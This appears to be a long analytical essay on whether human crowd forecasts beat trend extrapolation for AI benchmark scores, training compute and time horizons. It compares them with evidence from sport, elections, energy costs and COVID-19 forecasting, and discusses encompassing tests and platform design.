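A forecaster could try to switch to the new rate as soon as the pace changes. Ho and colleagues tested this on simulated data. With moderate noise, their method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but it also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations without one. In the real data, growth sped up by a factor of 1.95, just below the threshold of 2 they had set. The change in 2024 is probably real, since METR's separate measurements show it too, but a forecaster who switched at every apparent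 change would often switch when the pace had not changed.

The reason the pace changed also matters, and a line through past scores can't reveal it. Naam reports that, by METR's estimate, Anthropic's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025, and that METR credits most of this to AI helping with research. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of it. The faster pace should end when budgets stop growing so quickly if spending is the main cause, but it could increase further if the main cause is AI's help with research.

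### Benchmark trends and real work

Naam's main criticism is that these trends are little help in judging what AI can do at work. OpenAI has published internal data on how often its models succeed at real research tasks of different lengths, and Google DeepMind has published a similar chart. Naam calculates from these that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools.

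Estimates based on the Capabilities Index are about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times a generally skilled programmer, while an expert who knows the project can be up to ten times faster. If company researchers are that much faster, the unexplained gap shrinks to a factor of three or four.

A constant 33-fold gap would only delay the trend by about 20 months, which is five doublings at four months each. Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon on internal tasks rose far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trends predict.

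The data cover only four months at one company, and OpenAI changed its method between its September and November reports. The mix of tasks may also have changed. Researchers who trust a model more will probably give it harder and vaguer work, which would hold down its success rate even as the model improves. A benchmark with fixed tasks doesn't have this problem. Still, these are the most direct data on real research work, and they are a reason to be cautious about converting a benchmark trend into a date for automated research.

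The company data don't show that the trend lines forecast the benchmarks badly. If a line predicts that METR will measure an 80% horizon of eight hours and METR does, the forecast was right, even if OpenAI's researchers get only 16 minutes of reliable work from the same model. In that case, the horizon is a poor guide to usefulness. Naam accepts that the charts may be correct about benchmarks. Crowd forecasts and trend lines both predict METR's measurement, so the company data don't change the error of either.

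The original *AI 2027* scenario may have failed on both counts. According to Naam, it predicted that by late 2026 AI would complete tasks that take people months, measured on a scale like METR's. Even one month of work is about 20 times the nine hours that the Capabilities Index implies. That would make the scenario's forecast of the measured quantity wrong, though it assumed accelerating growth and wasn't a naive baseline. Its writers have since revised their forecasts.

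### When a trend line is hard to beat

A longer series gives a more accurate estimate of the growth rate. Under Farmer and Lafond's formula, a two-year forecast based on two past yearly changes has a spread 29% wider than one based on ten, even if the volatility is known. In practice the volatility is unknown, and forecasts from short series can be badly wrong. *Forecasting AI Forecasting* fitted lines to three record scores on ForecastBench and projected that AI would match superforecasters in 2028 or 2034, depending on which version of the score it used. A long series doesn't protect a forecast against a change of pace, such as the one in the compute record in 2012.

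Trend lines on benchmarks are most useful when scores are in the middle of the range. A gain of one logit raises a score from 50% to 73%, but only from 2% to 5% or from 95% to 98%. Near either end, every forecasting rule looks accurate in percentage points, including persistence, which predicts no change. It is also hard to tell from a score near zero how fast it will rise once models start solving the problems. Near the top, the main risk is an unknown ceiling on the score.

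Persistence, which forecasts no change, is hard to beat over a few months. Over one or two years a trend line usually does better, because even an outdated growth rate is closer to the truth than zero growth. Beyond that, errors in the growth rate dominate. Forecasts that assume doubling every four months and every seven months differ by a factor of 1.6 after six months and 86 after five years. Ho and colleagues extended their trend by three years, to October 2028, and got a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

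A trend line is also reliable only if the measurement stays the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.2 logits higher on SWE-bench Verified when it runs in the best public program instead of Pimpale and colleagues' simple one. That difference is most of a year's progress at the average pace of the AI Digest benchmarks.

Trend lines for training compute are therefore hard for a crowd to beat over the next year or two, because they draw on more than a decade of data and compute has no ceiling. However, companies now disclose less of that data. Trend lines are easier to beat on a benchmark with only one or two records, especially after a sudden jump. After a jump in MATH scores, for example, they overshot the 2023 result by 15 to 24 points.

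## How do people fare against simple rules in fields with more data?

The AI comparisons so far depend on a few dozen outcomes, and one strong model often determined several at once. Other fields have far more data. A public archive of epidemic forecasts held over 92 million predictions by May 2022, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Researchers have also compared people with simple rules in sport, film, politics and energy. They mostly ran the simple rules themselves, so their comparisons need less reconstruction than the AI ones.

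### Sport and film

Prediction markets usually beat simple models, but Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction Without Markets*, measured by how much. For American football, they used 7,152 games from 1978 to 2008. Their simplest rule gave the home team a 58% chance of winning every game. A slightly better model also used the two teams' results over their last 16 games:

chance of a home win = 0.58 + (*R*home − *R*away) / 2

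where *R* is the share of those games that a team won. If the home team had won 12 of its 16 games and the visitors 8, its chance would be 0.58 + (0.75 − 0.5)/2, or about 70%. Goel and colleagues converted these chances into winning margins to compare them with the Las Vegas betting market.

They also forecast the opening-weekend revenue of 97 films. The simplest rule predicted the average, $8.1 million, for every film. The better model used the number of screens showing the film and the number of web searches for it in the week before. The market was the Hollywood Stock Exchange, where people trade with play money.

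| Root-mean-square error | Football (points) | Film revenue (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest rule | 14.5 | 1.90 |
| Simple model | 13.7 | 0.69 |
| Market | 13.3 | 0.65 |

The market's error was only 3% smaller than the simple model's for football and 6% smaller for films. In 19,633 baseball games, the market and the model had the same error to two decimal places. The averaged forecasts of participants in an online contest with cash prizes for accuracy did almost as well as the football market, with an error of 13.4 points, though they covered only 2,017 games.

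In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander replied that these percentages look small because sport is deliberately hard to predict. Leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, so most of the error would remain however good the forecaster was. Alexander preferred to compare gains. In football, the model improved on the home-team rule by 0.8 points by accounting for which teams were playing and how good they were. The market improved on the model by another 0.4 points, half as much.

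The football figures are consistent with this. The market's squared error was only 16% lower than the simplest rule's. If the remaining 84% was luck, the market achieved all the possible improvement over that rule, and the simple model achieved about two-thirds of it. Goel and colleagues tried to improve on the market by correcting for which teams were playing, but the error stayed at 13.3 points. That rules out simple mistakes by the market, but a much better forecaster might still beat it.

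In the other comparisons, the market's gain over the model was much less than half the model's gain over the baseline. In games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record, the errors were 15.1 points for the home-team rule, 13.5 for the model and 13.2 for Las Vegas, so the market's gain was a fifth of the model's. For films it was 3% (0.04 against 1.21), even though films aren't designed to earn unpredictable amounts. The typical error was a factor of 1.9 for the film market and 2.0 for the model, and with 97 films that difference could be chance.

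Alexander says the number of screens already separates small independent films from blockbusters, so the market has little to add. This seems right, and it matters for AI because the film model uses current information closely related to the outcome rather than extrapolating past revenue. The nearest equivalent among the AI baselines is Pimpale and colleagues' use of Chatbot Arena ratings, which narrowly beat the crowd on two of three benchmarks.

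Astral Codex Ten also argues that world events are more predictable than sport. Metaculus' professional forecasters beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.13 on the Brier score, while football markets beat it by only 0.04. But a constant 50% is a very weak baseline when most of the events are unlikely. If 14% of them happen, forecasting 14% every time also beats 50% by 0.13, without any knowledge of the individual questions.

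### Politics

The best-known study of experts and simple rules is Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Goel and colleagues, statistical models in the study beat individual experts and also compared favourably with the experts' combined forecasts, which are more like a crowd median. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had a similar result for its trend rule.

Research on American elections shows how a poor baseline can make a crowd look good. Early studies found that the Iowa Electronic Markets, where people bet on elections, predicted results better than opinion polls. But a poll measures how people would vote that day, and a candidate's lead months before an election often shrinks. Two political scientists, Erikson and Wlezien, corrected the polls for this and got better forecasts than the market's. Using raw polls as forecasts is like using a persistence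 baseline, because it means assuming today's lead will last.

### The cost of energy technologies

The closest parallel to AI progress is a comparison of energy technology cost forecasts, *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021). The human forecasts came from expert elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists for a central estimate and a range of future costs. The other forecasts came from four models that extrapolate past costs. Meng and colleagues made the models' forecasts as of various past years, then compared both kinds of forecast with actual 2019 costs for six technologies.

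Some of the models use Moore's law, which here means that costs fall by a constant percentage each year. This is log-linear extrapolation. The others use Wright's law, under which costs fall by a constant percentage each time total production doubles. For example, if each doubling cuts costs by 20% and production doubles every two years, costs fall by about 11% a year. The two laws give the same forecast as long as production grows at a constant rate. Wright's law gave the best forecasts of the six rules that Nagy and colleagues tested, but it requires the forecaster to predict production as well.

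The models did better than the experts. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from a co-author's institute, reports that the models' medians were closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. The models' 5th to 95th percentile ranges were also much more likely to contain the actual cost. Both methods underestimated progress, with medians above the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Together, these results imply that the experts predicted higher costs than the models for at least four technologies.

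With only six comparisons, the models would have an 11% chance of winning at least five even if the two methods were equally good. The technologies are also related, because the same policies and market forces affected the whole energy sector. Meng and colleagues think these probably explain why costs fell faster than either method predicted. They warn against concluding that models are better in general. Elicitation may be the only option for a new technology with no cost history.

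Experts may have social reasons to be cautious. Gambhir, an energy researcher interviewed by Quartz, said that experts risk ridicule if they forecast an 80% fall in costs over ten years, even though solar costs have already fallen that fast. If this caution is common, experts' forecasts will err in the same direction, and taking the median won't remove the error. But experts do update their forecasts. In *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, specialists surveyed in 2020 expected costs about 50% lower than specialists had predicted in 2015.

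The experts' ranges were also too narrow, a problem that extends beyond energy. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that retrospective reviews of expert technology forecasts often find serious overconfidence. Participants in the AI Digest survey were also overconfident about revenue, though not about benchmark scores.

In a newer method, experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much it has to be customised for each site, and researchers then look up how fast costs fell for similar technologies. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a test on solar and wind power, in which the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. Experts could similarly judge which older benchmarks should supply the growth rate for a new AI benchmark's baseline.

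### COVID-19 models and the persistence baseline

Unlike most AI tournaments, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub entered its own persistence baseline. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared it with 27 other models over 79 weeks. The baseline's median was the number of deaths reported in the latest week, and its spread came from past weekly changes. A state where deaths usually changed by 200 from week to week would have a range about ten times as wide as one where they changed by 20. The random-walk formula for an AI trend sets its spread the same way. But a range on both sides of the latest value makes sense for deaths because they can rise or fall, and it doesn't for a frontier record, which can't get worse.

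Cramer and colleagues scored the forecasts with the weighted interval score, a close relative of CRPS. For an interval that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − *α*, the penalty is

width + (2/*α*) × distance of the outcome from the interval

where the distance is zero if the outcome is inside. Suppose a 50% interval runs from 100 to 140 deaths and the outcome is 150. The penalty is 40 + 4 × 10 = 80. The full score combines the penalties for many intervals with the error of the median, and lower is better.

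Overall, 18 of the 27 models beat persistence. The best was the Hub's own combined forecast, which had 39% less error than persistence. For most of the period, this forecast was the median of all the submitted models. It was rarely the most accurate for a particular state and week, but it was the only one to beat persistence in every location.

The models' advantage over persistence, a rule that repeats last week's number, grew with the horizon, as it probably does for AI records. Only 11 models beat this baseline one week ahead, while 19 did four weeks ahead. A third of these specialist models had at least as much error as the baseline, despite having plenty of data. Most of those models came from research groups, so expertise alone doesn't guarantee beating even a weak baseline.

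### Human crowds in the epidemic

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) tested human forecasters directly in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*. For 21 weeks from October 2020, volunteers forecast cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead by adjusting a distribution in a web application. The crowd was small, with 32 participants overall and about six contributing to a typical forecast. The only two people who took part every week were among the study's authors.

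One rival model estimated how many people each infected person was infecting and assumed this number would stay the same. That roughly continues the latest exponential trend in infections, so the model is the study's closest equivalent to a trend baseline. The table shows errors for forecasts made two weeks ahead, relative to the median of the other models submitted to the German and Polish Forecast Hub.

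| | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| Other models combined | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Latest exponential trend | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Deaths calculated from earlier cases | – | 1.22 |

From these figures, the crowd's error was 36% smaller than the trend model's for cases and 30% smaller for deaths. Part of the advantage comes from comparing several people's combined forecast with a single model's. The combined models did worse than the crowd on cases but better on deaths, probably because deaths follow cases with a delay that a model can calculate but people find hard to judge.

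The crowd was overconfident. Its 90% intervals contained the actual number of cases only 55% of the time two weeks ahead and 38% of the time four weeks ahead. But its medians were accurate enough that it still had the best overall score on cases.

Results were mixed in a later study, *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*. A combined crowd forecast beat the models when the researchers scored errors on a logarithmic scale, but lost to them on the ordinary scale. The weeks with the highest numbers dominate the average error on the ordinary scale, so the logarithmic result is the better guide for AI compute and revenue.

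Experience with similar events seems to matter too. Bosse and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people beat computer models at forecasting two American flu seasons but did slightly worse than the models on an outbreak of chikungunya, a disease new to most of the affected region. Forecasters have seen many flu seasons, but they have seen few AI benchmarks go from release to saturation, and no earlier period of AI progress quite like the current one.

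### When it pays to forecast less than the trend

The German case forecasts show that the crowd beat the trend model because it gained more accuracy when a trend ended than it lost while the trend lasted. In October 2020, cases were growing exponentially and the crowd's forecasts were too low. Cases peaked in November, after the government had announced a partial lockdown. Every forecast overshot, but the trend model overshot most and the crowd adapted fastest. When cases rose again in December, the trend model captured the growth slightly better than the others.

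Continuing a series too flatly is known as trend damping. It can be a deliberate judgement that growth will slow, but it can also come from exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how quickly a quantity grows when it is repeatedly multiplied. If a quantity goes from 100 to 200 to 400, someone who keeps adding 200 expects 1,000 after three more steps, while continued doubling gives 3,200. The web application in the German and Polish study may also have encouraged damping, because it opened with a no-change forecast that participants had to adjust.

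The algebra that compared a crowd with persistence also shows when damping helps. Suppose the trend line predicts a gain of *G*, on whatever scale suits the quantity, and the crowd predicts only a share *k* of it. The crowd is closer to the outcome whenever the actual gain is less than

*G* × (1 + *k*) / 2

Steinhardt's guess that MATH scores would rise at 60% of their earlier pace would therefore beat his trend line if the actual gain was less than 80% of the gain the trend predicted. The actual gain was 55%, so damping the trend made the forecast much more accurate. The LEAP experts' median forecast for METR's 80% time horizon damps the 4.2-month trend line about as much (in logarithms), but the record jumped in May, so the median will probably be too low.

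The risk of a sudden slowdown doesn't by itself justify a damped median. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the trend continues exactly and a 30% chance that growth stops. The median outcome is then the full trend, and predicting it minimizes the average absolute error. The 30% chance of a stop belongs in the lower part of the distribution. A median below the trend line is right only if growth is more likely than not to fall short of the trend, as it was in Germany once the lockdown had begun. In energy, where costs fell faster than the models predicted, any damping made the forecasts worse.

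### Which of these fields are most like AI?

Sport is the least like AI, because the quantities being forecast don't grow and decades of similar games make a simple model reliable. Energy costs are a better match because they mostly move in one direction, forecasts look years ahead, and the same forces affect many technologies at once. But energy costs change much more slowly. An 80% fall in ten years is a fivefold improvement, while the compute used to train frontier AI models has grown nearly fivefold every year. Many energy technologies also have long cost histories, which favours the extrapolation models.

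Epidemics are closer to AI in speed. If cases double every two weeks, a four-week forecast covers two doublings, while a time horizon that doubles every 4.2 months doubles almost three times in a year. But cases fall after a peak, so overshooting can produce very large errors, whereas an AI record at worst stands still. The German and Polish results therefore probably overstate how much a crowd would gain by damping an AI trend.

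Sudden jumps occur in both fields but affect different baselines. When an American state reported a backlog of old deaths in a single week, the persistence baseline carried the inflated number forward and did badly, while most of the other models were barely affected. A jump in an AI record is usually real progress that lasts, so persistence still starts from the right value. The trend line does badly instead, as it did after the jump in MATH scores.

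## What would it mean if a crowd could not beat extrapolation?

If crowds keep losing to trend lines as more AI questions resolve, even lines chosen in advance, we would still need to know why. The forecasts might be out of date, in which case a platform could remind people to update them. But if past values contain everything anyone can know about next year's record, reminders won't help, and forecasters could spend their time better on other questions.

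### Six explanations for a loss

More than one of these explanations could be true at once, but each implies something else that we should be able to observe.

| Why the crowd lost | What else we should see |
|---|---|
| Past values hold all the usable information | Nobody beats the line, including the best forecasters and models that use other data |
| The crowd is extrapolating too, with added noise | Forecasts scatter around the line, and the loss shrinks as the crowd grows |
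| The crowd expects too little change | Most misses are too low, and multiplying every forecast gain by one factor repairs them |
| Forecasts are stale, poorly paid or limited by the interface | Fresh, well-paid and unrestricted forecasts do as well as a line drawn on the same day |
| The trend had a lucky period | The same rule loses in other years |
| The analyst chose the baseline with hindsight | The crowd loses to that rule but not to others that were just as defensible |

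A benchmark's past scores probably don't contain all the information useful for predicting its future scores. Pimpale and colleagues forecast record scores more accurately when they added Chatbot Arena ratings. A crowd could still fail to beat extrapolation if few forecasters find the additional information.

Noise can explain why individual forecasters lose to extrapolation, but not why a large crowd loses badly, because taking the median cancels most of the errors that forecasters don't share. If errors are independent and normally distributed, the median forecast of 15 people is typically off by about a third as much as one person's forecast, and the median of 400 people by about a sixteenth.

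Expecting slow change would be one such shared error. It fits the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where most participants expected too little progress in AI, but it fits the AI Digest survey less well. The crowd forecasts in that survey were too low on Cybench, OSWorld and revenue but too high on SWE-bench Verified and public concern, so multiplying them all by the same factor could not correct both kinds of error.

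Outdated information doesn't always make a forecast worse. The survey's organisers updated their reference figures several weeks after it opened, and Epoch AI found that some of the forecasts of slower progress on SWE-bench Verified started from the old record of 55%. The crowd's median for that benchmark was too high, so the outdated figure probably made the median more accurate. Hypermind's limits on the width of distributions are a clearer handicap, though they can't explain its biggest miss.

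Luck could decide whether a crowd beats extrapolation. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time of METR's 50% time horizon at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Over a year, the horizon would grow about fourfold at the slower pace and 6.5-fold at the faster one. A crowd that always expected fivefold growth would beat the 2024 trend line in a full year at the faster pace and lose to it in a year at the slower pace.

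Revised data can also introduce hindsight. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that its March correction lowered the horizons of recent models more than those of earlier ones, which flattened the trend. An analyst who scores January forecasts against a line through the corrected data is using a growth rate that nobody could have calculated in January.

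### The reasons forecasters gave

Some participants in the AI Digest survey explained their answers, which is more direct evidence of how they reasoned. But only a few dozen did so for Cybench, and they may not be typical.

On Cybench, where the median forecast was too low, Epoch AI found that some participants argued that the benchmark was hard instead of extrapolating past scores. Difficulty by itself is a weak reason to forecast slow progress, because the current score already reflects it. A better argument would be that the unsolved tasks are much harder than the solved ones. Binksmith and colleagues had told participants in the survey that the fastest professional teams needed between 2 minutes and 25 hours, depending on the task, which offers some support for that argument.

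Many participants also thought laboratories would avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, because a system that does well on it looks capable of real cyberattacks. This is a good kind of reason to depart from the trend, since a change in what laboratories publish wouldn't show up in past scores. But Epoch AI thinks forecasters overestimated this reluctance.

On OSWorld, the cautious forecasters thought the tasks needed visual skills that language models lacked. Many of the tasks can be done without a graphical interface, but this was not widely known at the time. Extrapolating the trend would have avoided this mistake about the test, because it doesn't require knowing what the tasks involve.

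The optimists on SWE-bench Verified had plausible arguments too: labs worked hard to improve on this benchmark, coding suits reasoning models, and scores tend to rise quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-curve. Epoch AI considers these arguments broadly right and can't fully explain why the record stopped at about 81%. The S-curve argument is also a form of extrapolation, much like fitting a straight line on the logit scale.

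The RE-Bench forecasts look most like those of a crowd that extrapolates with noise. Participants who forecast between 0.9 and 1.2 tended to rely on earlier rates of improvement, but they got different answers, apparently because they used different data. Several who forecast below 0.9 gave hardly any reason, and one called their forecast a naive guess. The median forecast was still within 0.03 of the result.

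Given these explanations, the misses are unlikely to share one cause. Ignoring the trend seems to have made the crowd's forecasts worse on Cybench, while on FrontierMath many people reacted too strongly to a single new result.

### When a losing crowd still adds information

A crowd can be less accurate than a trend line and still know something that the line leaves out. Economists check for this with an encompassing test, which The Economics Network's *Forecast encompassing tests as a means of forecast comparison* explains for students. The version by the economists Fair and Shiller takes many past questions and fits

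outcome = *a* + *b* × crowd + *c* × trend

by ordinary regression. If *b* is zero and *c* is not, the crowd's forecast is redundant once you have the trend. As Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1998), in *Tests for Forecast Encompassing*, put it, one forecast encompasses another if the best combination puts all the weight on it. In the Economics Network's example, which uses artificial data, one forecast has a mean error of 2.30 and the other 0.34. The worse forecast gets a coefficient of 0.01, too small to distinguish from zero, so it adds nothing.

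In the invented example below, a crowd and a trend line forecast how many points four benchmark records will gain in a year.

| Benchmark | Actual gain | Crowd | Trend line | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 14 | 24 | 19 |
| B | 30 | 36 | 26 | 31 |
| C | 40 | 28 | 48 | 38 |
| D | 18 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Mean error | | 9 | 6 | 1.5 |

The crowd is less accurate than the line on every benchmark, with a skill score of −0.5 against it. But their errors are always in opposite directions, so combining the two forecasts partly cancels them. The regression gives *a* = 0, *b* = 0.4 and *c* = 0.6, which fits these tidy numbers exactly. For benchmark A, the combined forecast is 0.4 × 14 + 0.6 × 24 = 20, which matches the actual result. Even an equally weighted average of the two forecasts has only a quarter of the line's error.

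A positive *b* means that some combination is better than the line alone, though not necessarily an equal one. Suppose neither forecast is biased, the crowd's typical error is *k* times the line's, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. An equal average then has a smaller mean squared error than the line if

*k*² + 2*ρk* < 3

If the crowd's errors and the trend line's are uncorrelated, the average of the two forecasts is more accurate than the line alone even when the crowd's error is up to 73% larger than the line's. If the correlation is 0.8, the crowd's error can be only about 11% larger.

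Correlated errors are a problem in AI forecasting because one unexpectedly strong or weak model shifts the errors of both the crowd and the trend forecast in the same direction. Both forecasts were too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench, so averaging the crowd with the published trend forecast could not have beaten the better of the two. On MATH in June 2023, the errors clearly went in opposite directions. Hypermind's crowd was 5.5 points too low and Steinhardt's trend line was 15.5 points too high, so their average would have missed by 5.0 points, slightly less than the crowd alone.

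On AI data, it is better to run the regression on forecast and actual gains than on scores, because two forecasts of a score that already stands at 70% will both track the outcome just by starting from 70%. It is also better to divide the gains by each series' volatility. Sample size is a harder problem. If crowd forecasts and trend lines typically differ by half as much as the remaining error in the combined forecast, it takes about 100 independent questions for a *b* of 0.4 to be two standard errors from zero. Harvey and colleagues also found that the usual significance test is unreliable when errors aren't normally distributed, and they are unlikely to be for benchmark records with sudden jumps.

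Until there are that many outcomes, equal weights are a sensible default. Economists have repeatedly found that a simple average predicts better than a combination with weights tuned to past data, a result known as the forecast combination puzzle. One explanation, given in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), is that when the best weights are close to equal, estimating them can add more error than the better weights would remove. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) recommends removing known biases from each forecast before combining the two, but with only a handful of AI outcomes, even the direction of a crowd's bias may be uncertain.

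### How to use a forecast that may not beat the trend

If crowds can't beat the trend, anyone who needs a number for next year should start from the trend line (or from persistence, if there is no clear trend) and depart from it only for a reason that past values couldn't already reflect. One test is whether the same argument would have worked equally well a year earlier. "This benchmark is very hard" was just as true a year ago, and scores rose anyway. "Another year of this growth would cost more than any company can pay" may not have been true then, and that kind of argument would have kept people from extrapolating OpenAI's 2018 compute trend.

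Even if the crowd's median is usually worse than extrapolation, a large gap between the two is a good reason to read the forecasters' explanations, because someone may know something relevant. LEAP's expert panel gave a median of 3.4 hours for METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026, while a trend that doubles every 4.2 months gave 6.0 hours. A user with no opinion about which is right could average the logarithms and plan for about 4.5 hours. A user who finds the case for a slowdown convincing could go lower, but should write down how much lower and why, so that they can score the adjustment later.

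### What platforms could change

*Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) describes Foretell, a forecasting project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that measured its crowd against the trend from the start. Its roughly 1,000 registered forecasters were mainly graduate students. CSET wanted to know which of three scenarios for 2025 was becoming more likely. In one of them, tensions between the United States and China rise while the AI industry booms. Nobody can score a forecast of a whole scenario, so Page and colleagues broke each one into measurable quantities such as trade, visas and defence contracts.

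For each quantity, they projected the past values forward by exponential smoothing, a trend method that gives recent values more weight. They showed forecasters the past values, asked for a forecast, and calculated

trend departure = (crowd forecast − projection) / width of the projection's 95% interval

The crowd expected US–China trade of $505 billion in 2021, $142 billion below the projection. Dividing that gap by the interval's width of $156 billion gives a departure of 0.9. Averaging related departures provides an overall measure for a scenario. The average across trade, visas, public opinion and military incursions was 0.6 in the direction of rising tension.

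Dividing each gap by the width of the interval makes different quantities comparable, but a surprise widens later intervals, which makes the next surprise look smaller. Trade in 2019 was $109 billion below its projection. That gap was smaller than the one forecast for 2021, but it counted as a departure of 1.5 because the interval was only $71 billion wide. The 2019 shortfall then widened the interval for 2021.

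Page and colleagues argue that the choice of projection shouldn't matter much because they were interested only in big changes. That is reasonable for trade but less convincing for AI, where projections from defensible rules can differ several-fold after a year or two. A platform would therefore need to publish its rule and keep to it.

Other platforms could also show the baseline next to the question. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* describes SAGE, a system that showed people statistical models' forecasts and then combined human and machine forecasts. In a competition with 1,085 users and 398 questions, SAGE was more accurate than a version with no machine forecasts. The improvement could have come from showing people the machine forecasts, from combining those forecasts with the human ones, or from both.

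Forecasters who are shown the trend line may copy it. Their errors would then be more like the line's, so averaging the crowd's forecast with the line would help less. A platform could limit this by hiding the line until a person has made a first forecast, much as Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast at first on many tournament questions.

Scoring forecasters against the trend would also discourage copying it. Metaculus's Baseline score compares a forecast with a flat distribution, and a platform could use the trend's distribution instead. The score would be the natural logarithm of the ratio of the forecaster's density at the outcome to the trend's. Someone who copies the trend would get zero, and someone who gives the outcome twice the trend's density would get about 0.69. Forecasters can't influence the trend's density, so they would still do best by reporting what they believe.

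Finally, platforms could ask directly about departures from the trend, such as whether a record will end the year above the 90th percentile of the trend's distribution. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked for the probability of a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute over some two-year period before 2029. The organisers worked with experts on the definition, but some participants still seem to have understood it differently. A question tied to a published trend line on a single benchmark would be narrower and probably easier to interpret.

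### What a loss would not prove

A crowd that loses to extrapolation on next year's benchmark scores could still be useful for forecasting events that have no series to extrapolate. Mellers, McCoy and Tetlock argue that geopolitics is a poor subject for algorithms because the data are hard to quantify and it is often unclear which past events are comparable. People do most of the forecasting there, and algorithms mainly help combine their answers.

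The AI Digest survey included three questions of this kind, about whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts all three increases as having happened. The crowd's Brier score, calculated from those medians, is 0.26. That is far better than the 1.0 for a rule that assigns no probability to change, but no better than answering 50% each time. Three related questions are weak evidence, and OpenAI replaced its rating system during the year. Binksmith and colleagues had expected the weapons question to have no clear answer, and without it the crowd's score improves to 0.14.

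A crowd whose median forecast is poor can still give good probabilities for unlikely outcomes. Suppose extrapolation gives a 2% chance that a record will go unbroken for two years, and a crowd that knows about funding problems gives 10%. It would take many questions to show which was right, as with the rare events in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

Most years contain no break in the trend, so a crowd that is better at forecasting breaks can still do worse than extrapolation in most years. Suppose extrapolation has an error of 0.1 in each of nine ordinary years and 2.0 in the tenth, when growth stops, while the crowd has an error of 0.2 in each ordinary year and 0.8 in the tenth. The crowd does worse in nine of the ten years, but its average error is 0.26, compared with 0.29 for extrapolation. Someone who compared them after nine years would have chosen extrapolation just before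 the year in which the crowd was more accurate.

A trend line's success over one year also doesn't show that it will hold for decades, because errors in its growth rate compound.

A serious objection to this reassurance is that the trend is public and takes a minute to calculate. If a crowd can't use it on a question that resolves within a year, it is hard to see why we should trust the same people on questions with no data and no feedback. The survey offers some support for this objection. On the weapons question, many participants argued that models would struggle to develop novel threats. But a model could also meet OpenAI's criterion by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training, and participants underestimated that possibility. As on Cybench, they focused on how hard the task was and expected too little of the models.

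The strength of the objection depends on why the crowd lost. If forecasters neglect available evidence, they will probably do the same on harder questions, where nothing will correct them. If the cause was mechanical, such as old forecasts or a bad interface, the loss is much weaker evidence about their judgement. It therefore seems reasonable to trust a losing crowd somewhat less on questions without a trend, unless there is good evidence of a mechanical cause. But those questions have no trend line to use instead, and the realistic alternative to the crowd may be a single expert or a guess.

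Short-run results could also help in deciding which forecasters to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to identify the LEAP panellists who were most accurate on questions like the coding test and see what they believe about other topics. Scoring them against the trend over several periods would be safer, because people who always expect rapid progress will look skilled in a year of rapid progress. In the institute's 2022 tournament, there was almost no link between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks.

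### What a win would have shown

Foretell's crowd did beat extrapolation on the first 16 quantities to resolve. CSET's *Crowd Outperforms Projections from Historical Data in Early Results*, published in March 2021, reports a mean error on the trend-departure scale of 0.34 for the crowd and about 0.55 for the projection. The crowd was clearly closer on eight quantities and the projection on three, with five ties. In another version, CSET gives errors of 0.28 and 0.54, with nine wins, two losses and five ties for the crowd. The versions differ on whether the Defense Department's AI contracts came in above or below the projection, but the crowd wins in both.

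CSET didn't run an encompassing test, but its second version lists enough figures to do so. All the departures are measured from the projection, so one can regress the actual departure on the crowd's:

actual departure = −0.15 + 1.1 × crowd's departure

The slope is close to 1, with a standard error of about 0.14. When the crowd expected a quantity to leave its trend, the quantity usually did, and by about as much as the crowd had predicted. The best combination of crowd forecast and trend projection therefore gives the crowd nearly all the weight. An equal average of the two would have had an error of about 0.38, worse than the crowd alone.

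This is a convincing win because it shows that the crowd knew something the past values didn't contain. It also shows that averaging the crowd's forecast with the projection doesn't always help, though it can on a single question. For example, the crowd forecast $510 billion of US–China trade for 2020 and the projection was $635 billion. Trade came to $560 billion, so the average of the two would have missed by only about $12 billion.

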